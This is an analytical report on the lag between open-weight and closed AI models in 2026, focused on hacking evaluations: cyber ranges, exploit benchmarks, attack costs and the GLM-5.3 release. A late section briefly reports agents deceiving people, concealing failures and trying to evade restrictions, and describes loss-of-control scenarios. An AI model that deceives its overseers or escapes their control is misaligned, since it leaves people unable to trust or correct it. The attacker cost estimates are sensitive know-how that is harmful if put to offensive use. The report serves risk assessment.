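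A model's estimated lag can depend heavily on the test, as it does for Kimi K3. On the SemiAnalysis tests, K3 scored higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Raschka puts K3's lag at 95 days. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. If the trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but would never do so on the ECI.

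The trend also depends on the starting date. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found the longest lag on record in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus after 9.8 months. The threshold study found its shortest lag only weeks later, with R1. V3 answered without first reasoning at length, and yaroslavvb scored all models on the hard benchmarks of 2026, which favour reasoning. A trend line therefore slopes down if it starts with V3, but can easily slope up if it starts with R1.

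### The lag from 2023 to 2026

The analyses agree much better about the early period. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that open models were about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the same Epoch AI report for a lag of five to 22 months, depending on the task. The WeirdML post also found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

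Those lags were long partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time. Bogaart and colleagues note that it held the top of the ECI for longer than any other model. While it did, the lag kept growing but the score gap did not, so the lag made open-weight models look further behind in ability than they were.

The next advance in closed models, OpenAI's o1, briefly opened a large gap in scores. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best downloadable model on two benchmarks before DeepSeek released R1. o1 led Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. R1 then gave open-weight developers a strong reasoning model within months of the first closed one.

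These are the main catch-ups with dates:

| Closed model | Open-weight match | Date of match | Months | Tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | Epoch AI's 2024 report |
| Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | Intelligence Index |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 7.5 | SemiAnalysis, first era |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | Threshold study |
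| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (update) | May 2025 | 8.5 | SemiAnalysis, second era |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 4.8 | SemiAnalysis, third era |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 | SemiAnalysis, third era |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | Intelligence Index |

DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5.2 each appear twice, matched to different closed models. GLM-5.2's lag is nearly twice as long on one set of tests as on the other. V3 matches GPT-4o only loosely, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

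The lag clearly fell between 2023 and early 2025, from well over a year for GPT-4 to between four and nine months for o1-preview. Since then, the direction of the trend has depended on which tests are used. The threshold study shows the lag growing, Dborin's average is flat, and SemiAnalysis finds it shrinking. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also describes a shrinking gap in performance, based on ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

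In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap was holding steady at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lowered the estimate to between three and five months and said K3 was the closest open models had come to closed ones since R1. The threshold study predates K3, so the growth it found may have stopped or reversed.

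For 2026 as a whole, a reasonable estimate of the lag is three to six months for coding and other tasks that developers train on heavily. For unfamiliar problems, seven to ten months is more likely. The second estimate is based on less data, and several of the known biases would make it too high.

### Equal scores and real work

Lambert, who has trained open models and advocates for them, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful than similarly scoring open models". Lambert expects closed models to keep their lead in work where a person constantly brings new problems, and open-weight models to spread in repetitive, automated work.

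Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that open-weight models handle long inputs less well than closed ones, and that people who use them as agents have to clear the context and start again more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But Lambert rejects the idea that this focus explains their success, and notes that open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks.

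Some measurements support the argument. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Mozilla reports 89% for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons, though the two were almost level on many coding tests at the time. SemiAnalysis staff also preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 scored higher on their own tests. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, so their preference does not reflect the models alone.

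Other evidence makes the argument less certain. Lambert's example of a model with excellent scores but little practical use as an agent is Gemini 3, which is closed. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the challenges of using open models, only 17% chose insufficient performance, and 27% chose the cost of infrastructure. Those developers may, however, have picked tasks that open-weight models could already do.

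The threshold study suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the lag on real tasks is longer than even its private benchmarks show. If the study and Lambert are right, the extra lag should be largest in long jobs, where small errors accumulate. Two models that get each step right 99% and 98% of the time would score nearly the same on a benchmark of short tasks, but the first would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and the second only 13%.

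## Lag and cost in tests of hacking ability

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and one failed step can block all the later ones, so hacking tests should show whether open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. The most detailed comparison, AISI's July 2026 study, used both short exercises and a complete simulated attack, and estimated the cost of each.

### AISI's narrow tasks

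AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out. The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks that test skills such as exploiting a software bug, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security. Another 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

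GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the best closed models at hacking four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

The lag probably shrank, but it is hard to say by how much. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, so matching an open-weight model to the wrong one would change its lag by more than half. The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 held at all four difficulty levels, but there were only eight expert tasks, so each one moves the success rate at that level by 12.5 percentage points. The matches also stayed the same when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, which is more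 reassuring.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, used different tests and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. It combined several hacking benchmarks into one score, by a method similar to the ECI's. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results, so a hosting bug is unlikely.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall capability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in hacking than in general. This fits the short lags in coding, since much of hacking is programming. Even so, GLM-5.2 was far behind the newest closed models, solving 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. Those two models came out only two months before GLM-5.2 and scored much higher than earlier closed models, so the four-month lag does not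 reflect the large gap in scores.

### A complete attack on a simulated network

The second part of the study used cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

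GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It was the most economical model up to step 7, by a small margin, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. Both open-weight models therefore lagged further on the range than on the narrow tasks, and V4-Pro's lag grew more.

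Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores imply. That would explain the result, but AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. The difference matters for a small operator because a person or a published tool could supply a missing skill, but a model that loses track of its plan needs constant supervision.

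The security research firm Irregular saw a similar pattern in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack but solved none of the suite's challenges.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. When steps must be completed in order, one difficult step can also lower a model's average, even if the model could have completed most of the later steps.

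The testers made no special effort to improve the models' performance, so the study probably underestimates what open-weight models can do, though AISI thinks only slightly. Better software around a model can help a lot. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an experiment, AgentFlow, in which an automated search for better agent software contributed a lot to an open-weight model's results. An operator who cares about one kind of attack has good reason to try a similar search.

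### What the attempts cost

AISI estimated costs from the prices that developers advertise for their own services:

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

On the narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved on every attempt, GLM-5.2 cost 40% as much as Opus 4.6. On those that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved on every attempt, V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5.

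V4-Pro's range run cost little more than one cent per million tokens. The rate is probably this low because an agent resends its history to the model at every step, so most of the tokens qualify for the provider's discount on stored input.

These costs are estimates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' services, so the true computing costs may have been different. The narrow-task averages include only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. They show that V4-Pro is extremely cheap for work it can do reliably, but not how much it costs to complete a difficult task.

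For difficult work, the useful figure is the expected cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

On a short task, a low price can make up for a low success rate. The price of one Opus run on the range would buy 71 runs of V4-Pro. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 71 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. But if it finishes a long attack one time in a thousand, 71 attempts give it only a 7% chance of finishing, and if it always gets stuck at the same step, more attempts will not help. V4-Pro's poor results on the range suggest that its chance of finishing is low, which is why its low price helps much less there than on narrow tasks.

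Still, V4-Pro could be the cheaper choice even if it rarely completed the attack. A closed model that costs $85 per run and finishes seven runs in ten costs about $121 per completed attack. At $1.19 per run, V4-Pro would cost $119 per completed attack if it finished one run in a hundred. AISI reports no complete run by V4-Pro, but ten runs are far too few to tell a 1% chance from zero.

Retrying is also riskier on a real network. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A company attacked a hundred times would have a hundred chances to notice. Cheap attempts are therefore most useful where defenders can't see the failures, such as when an attacker looks for bugs in a private copy of some software.

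### Kimi K3 completes the range

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. The July study left open whether open-weight developers would soon follow. Within weeks, AISI and CAISI partly answered that question by jointly testing Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release by 27 July.

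CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The first open-weight model to finish the range therefore did so between three and four months after the first closed model.

That lag measures the time to a first success, not to reliable success. By the time Kimi K3 was tested, the best closed models were finishing six or seven runs in ten. Kimi K3's result was closer to those from April, when a second closed model finished two runs in ten, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. With so few runs, the difference between one success and two is not statistically significant.

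Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software bug to attack a computer. CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 bugs.

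Both results can be true because The Last Ones contains a planted route that a model can complete by finding and combining known weaknesses, while ExploitBench requires a model to build a working exploit for modern, well-tested software. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had nearly caught up with the April frontier at combining known weaknesses, but not at building exploits.

### Epoch AI's and Lyptus's estimates

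Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the model on which the October 2026 lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, is based. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scores 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

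The research firm Lyptus measured time horizons instead, using 291 hacking tasks and with ten professional security experts taking part in the testing. It used METR's method, which fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(*b* × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

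According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had time horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. Time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models were 5.7 months behind. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* identifies the open-weight model as GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2.

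The lag and the doubling time are separate measurements that happen to be equal, which implies that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

Time horizons depend heavily on how testers run the models. Raising GPT-5.3-Codex's token budget from two million to ten million increased its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, used METR's method on five benchmarks that June and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. On that trend, horizons would have reached three hours in mid-2027, but Lyptus measured three hours for models from February 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from the testing, since Peters gave models only one attempt at each task.

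A lag is less sensitive to such choices, provided that open-weight and closed models gain about equally from a larger budget, but it is unclear whether they do. In AISI's tests, open-weight models still matched closed ones on narrow tasks after a large increase in the token limit, which suggests equal gains. But GLM-5.2 stopped making progress on the range with plenty of tokens left.

These are the main estimates of the lag in hacking ability:

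| Test | Open-weight model | Closed match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, time horizon | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI and AISI, first full run of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | 3 to 4 |
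| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they refer to different models. AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2's lag at its release, while Epoch AI's newsletter counts GLM-5.3's lag back from October, so its figure includes any time that had passed since that model came out.

The measured lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. GLM-5.2 only had to match the closed models of February, whereas GLM-5.3's score fell in the middle of the jump in closed models' scores in March and April.

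Given these differences, the studies agree fairly well. The lag for hacking in 2026 was about four to seven months, and the figures do not establish whether it rose or fell during the year.

### Zero Energy

Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Its designers planted no route for the model to find. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI meant it to remain difficult for some time.

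*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate Windows systems for office work, management and research. The network's protections include software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model started on a Linux machine connected to the network, but had no passwords. Its only instruction was to recover the scrambled form in which Windows stores the password of the research system's main administrator.

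On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. To get past the defences, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the same attack, so the cost fell by 61% from one model to its successor. The best run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. By comparison, a single Opus run on the much easier Last Ones cost $85, whether or not the model finished.

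AISI tested the models with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, so the public can't buy this attack for $168. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets anyone who wants fewer restrictions. The lag estimates don't reflect public access either, because CAISI switched off the closed developers' external safeguards to measure what the models could do. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards may first get real access to the ability when an equivalent open-weight model is released.

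Zero Energy was also easier than a well-defended company's network in some ways. No security team was watching, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, which Thesis9 notes in effect gave them a foothold from the start. The network was small and had no cloud services, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI nevertheless calls the result a lower bound, and Zorz says larger budgets, better software or human guidance could improve it.

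The missing security team may be the most important of these limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 100% at finding and exploiting bugs, up from 85%. At evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. It also failed to attack fully hardened targets. Models seem to have improved much faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed, and neither of AISI's ranges requires them to go unnoticed.

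AISI has published no Zero Energy results for an open-weight model, so the lag on it is unknown. The best available comparison is a set of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave to GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

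## The release of GLM-5.3 as a case

In one set of tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public for fear of misuse. For almost five months, few people outside a group of selected organisations could use a model with this ability, and then anyone could download one. The case gives some evidence about how long a developer's restrictions can delay the spread of an ability and what happens afterwards.

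### From Mythos Preview to published weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). It gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the company expected many other models to gain the same cyber capabilities and wanted defenders to have a head start. They say Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

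Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model became so capable that Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks of safety work and gave early access only to selected security partners. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's documentation states that its hacking ability grew faster than expected. Z.ai released the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 28 August.

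By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 improved most at the harder stages of an attack. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still behind both closed models. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published only a month earlier, scored 32% on that test.

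Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of a few closed developers controlling them. They also list the protections Z.ai added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded files, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

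*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai restricted access in a similar way, but only for two weeks. That is enough time to warn some software maintainers or fix a few serious bugs, but not to repair much of the world's software.

### The lag from Mythos Preview

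Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days, or 4.7 months, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 at 129 days, but outsiders could not yet run the model without Z.ai's supervision.

Barry used the Cyber ECI to estimate a lag of six to seven months for the same model. The estimate is that long mostly because Barry counted back from October. The same scores would give a lag of four to five months if counted back from 28 August.

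Epoch AI's index is also broader, combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. GLM-5.3 scores above the closed models of March on the index, but five points below Mythos Preview. The lag is 143 days only if GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are about equally good at the kind of attack one cares about. Otherwise, the lag behind Mythos Preview is longer and was still growing after GLM-5.3 came out.

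Mythos Preview also isn't a normal starting point for measuring a lag, since the usual formula counts only closed models that the public can use. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. If it was the first public model to do so, the lag at building exploits was only 80 days. But Fable 5 had safeguards against this use, and an attacker who could not get past them had to wait until August for a model with this ability.

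### Outside assessments

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far and, according to AsiaOne, put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

In Anthropic's assessment, which followed on 29 September, GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak in Anthropic's tests and in later ones.

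Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in people thinking that open-weight models are dangerous. But it also has an interest in showing that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as it said in April, and a near tie with a downloadable model doesn't help with that. Its findings point in the same direction as those of CAISI and a Japanese government body, neither of which sells models. The near tie is less certain. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, combining results from two versions of the test. GLM-5.3 did so on seven when the Japanese testers gave it one attempt at each bug. More attempts would have raised that number, but perhaps not to 21.

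The Japanese test almost led to the opposite conclusion. Japan's AI Safety Institute had reported on 2 October, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way and measured an average of 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

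The logs showed why. On 32 of the 41 bugs, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit, so anything it wrote there counted for nothing. The institute changed three settings that determined how its test software handled the model's reasoning, and ran both GLM models again:

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Bugs where it reached the top level | Bugs where it reached at least the third of five levels |
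|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold although its weights had not changed. Many comparisons of open and closed models rely on a tester setting up unfamiliar software correctly, and an error this large would hide any lag between them. The institute did not work out which of the three settings mattered most. The corrected result is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7 points. CAISI reported a higher figure, about 9.8, but counted the best of three attempts at each bug.

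The 41 attempts cost an estimated $679 in total, or about $17 per bug and $85 per bug on which the model reached the top level. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first level, but cost about half as much ($3.70 against $7.26) because of its lower price per token.

The institute warned against reading too much into these scores. It ran the JavaScript engine alone, without the other protections of a real browser, so a top-level result does not mean that the model could take over someone's computer. The bugs were also public, and the model may have seen analyses of them or working exploits during training. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, which gives some reason to suspect that it had.

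### The Firefox experiment

Memory is a much less likely explanation for a result that Epoch AI published on 30 October, because the targets were newer than the model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four co-authors, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 against the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The model worked offline, had up to 48 hours per version, and could use only information that was public when that version came out.

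It succeeded against all six, each time producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed.

A small operator with $20,000 a month could afford about twenty such successes, not counting the cost of preparation. Building the environment and running preliminary tests brought the team's total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000, which is over five months of that budget. Some of that paid for careful research that an attacker could skip. An attacker could also reuse a working set-up for every later version, as the team did, so attacks after the expensive first one would be cheap.

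The failure on Chrome suggests that good defences still matter a lot against a model this capable. Ament and colleagues do not consider it strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They reported one of the flaws involved to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks on Firefox harder. They also recommend that software makers get security fixes to users faster. Both browsers already ship updates every week, but the model needed less than two days.

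### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the warnings people made in April about what would happen if such abilities spread. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Zvi expected chaos, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in practically all software.

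Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that these fears were wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with attacks increasing faster than they already were but no sudden jump in risk.

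A run of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. It included flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and in GitLab, a service where companies store their code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident, although that industry has a long history of them. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

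Part of the disagreement is about words. A large rise in ordinary intrusions would be compatible with Lambert's acceleration and would also confirm some of the warnings. Chmura, for example, expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws in the months after April, with a higher risk of large disruptions. Saxe was already worried about GLM-5.3's predecessor in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. In Saxe's view, most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task, such as writing exploits, but privately run agents could help with many tasks at once. One person could supervise a team of agents through the stages of a break-in. That would make crime cheaper and more common, though there might never be a single catastrophic day.

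Lambert's best argument is that an attacker needs more than an exploit to do harm. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to set up a web page, bring victims to it, and carry out the rest of the operation. This is true of most attacks, so exploit benchmarks overstate what an operator can do on the day a model comes out.

The comparison between August and April is the weak point, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3's weights appeared. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, before Glasswing's members had found any of the flaws they discovered in those months. A calm autumn might mean that the ability was never very dangerous, or that the head start worked. Events after August can't show which explanation is right, because GLM-5.3 was released only after defenders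 had that head start.

### Reported attacks, and use by defenders

There is little public evidence that attackers use open-weight agents. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios gives no further details. The attack cannot have involved downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, since Z.ai had not yet published the weights. It may not have involved an open-weight model at all, because open-source agent software can also use a closed one.

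The Japanese institute mentions another kind of case, in which an attacker broke into a cloud system and ran an open-weight model on it. This is closer to the loss-of-control scenario than the attack in Taiwan, since the model ran on hardware its operator had not paid for. But a person installed the model, and getting onto such hardware without help is much harder for an agent.

In a broader review in September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, in contrast to incidents at American companies. This is mildly reassuring, but American companies investigate and publish such incidents themselves, while nobody collects reports from everyone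 who runs a downloaded model.

Defenders have used the models too. When Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2. Analysing an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a safeguard based only on the request will often block both. Attackers and defenders can both look for another model that will help, but defenders usually have less time.

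Z.ai also says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. The Firefox experiment shows how quickly an attacker could act before then.

### What a few quiet months can show

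How much the absence of a disaster should change anyone's mind depends on how often they had expected one. If disasters happen at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in a period of *t* years is

P(none) = e^(−*rt*)

For three months, *t* is 0.25. The chance of three months without a disaster is 5% if disasters happen once a month on average (*r* = 12), and 78% if they happen once a year. After three quiet months, someone who expected a disaster every month should doubt that view, while someone who expected one a year has learned very little. A person who had considered these two rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about sixteen times as likely as the higher one. If the two equally likely rates had instead been one disaster a year and one every ten years, the lower rate would now be only 1.25 times as likely.

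A few quiet months are therefore good evidence against the most alarming prediction, that an open model of this kind would quickly cripple the internet. They are very little evidence against the possibility of one very damaging attack every year or two, which would still be an excellent reason to delay a release.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the real rate probably rises at first, because criminals need time to build tools around a new model, as Epoch AI's team did, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months. Attacks that use open-weight models are also harder to attribute. Saxe points to two cases in which Anthropic documented criminals and spies using AI for large parts of their operations. Anthropic could describe them because the attackers were using its own service. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, no company would have had the logs. Public evidence of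 misuse will therefore be scarcer for open-weight models than for closed ones, even if the amount of misuse is the same.

The quiet since the release is also almost no evidence about agents acting outside anyone's control. In the attacks that Lambert and the earlier warnings described, a person chooses the target and wants the result. Nearly everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 could use it harmlessly while it is still capable enough to cause trouble under one careless operator, and three months is a short time to find out whether it is.

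### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately reducing the model's ability to build exploits before publishing the weights on 4 November. A few days earlier, Ament and colleagues had noted early benchmark results suggesting that the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Those results may have come from before the reduction, or the model may have remained strong after it.

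Reducing an ability is in principle a better safeguard than refusal training, which is often easy to reverse. If the ability is really missing, an operator has to teach it again, which takes suitable training data, some expertise and more computing than reversing refusal training, though how much more is uncertain. Building exploits draws on general skill at programming and at understanding how software fails. Moonshot's customers pay for those skills, and the company would not want to remove them. A model that keeps them may relearn the rest fairly easily.

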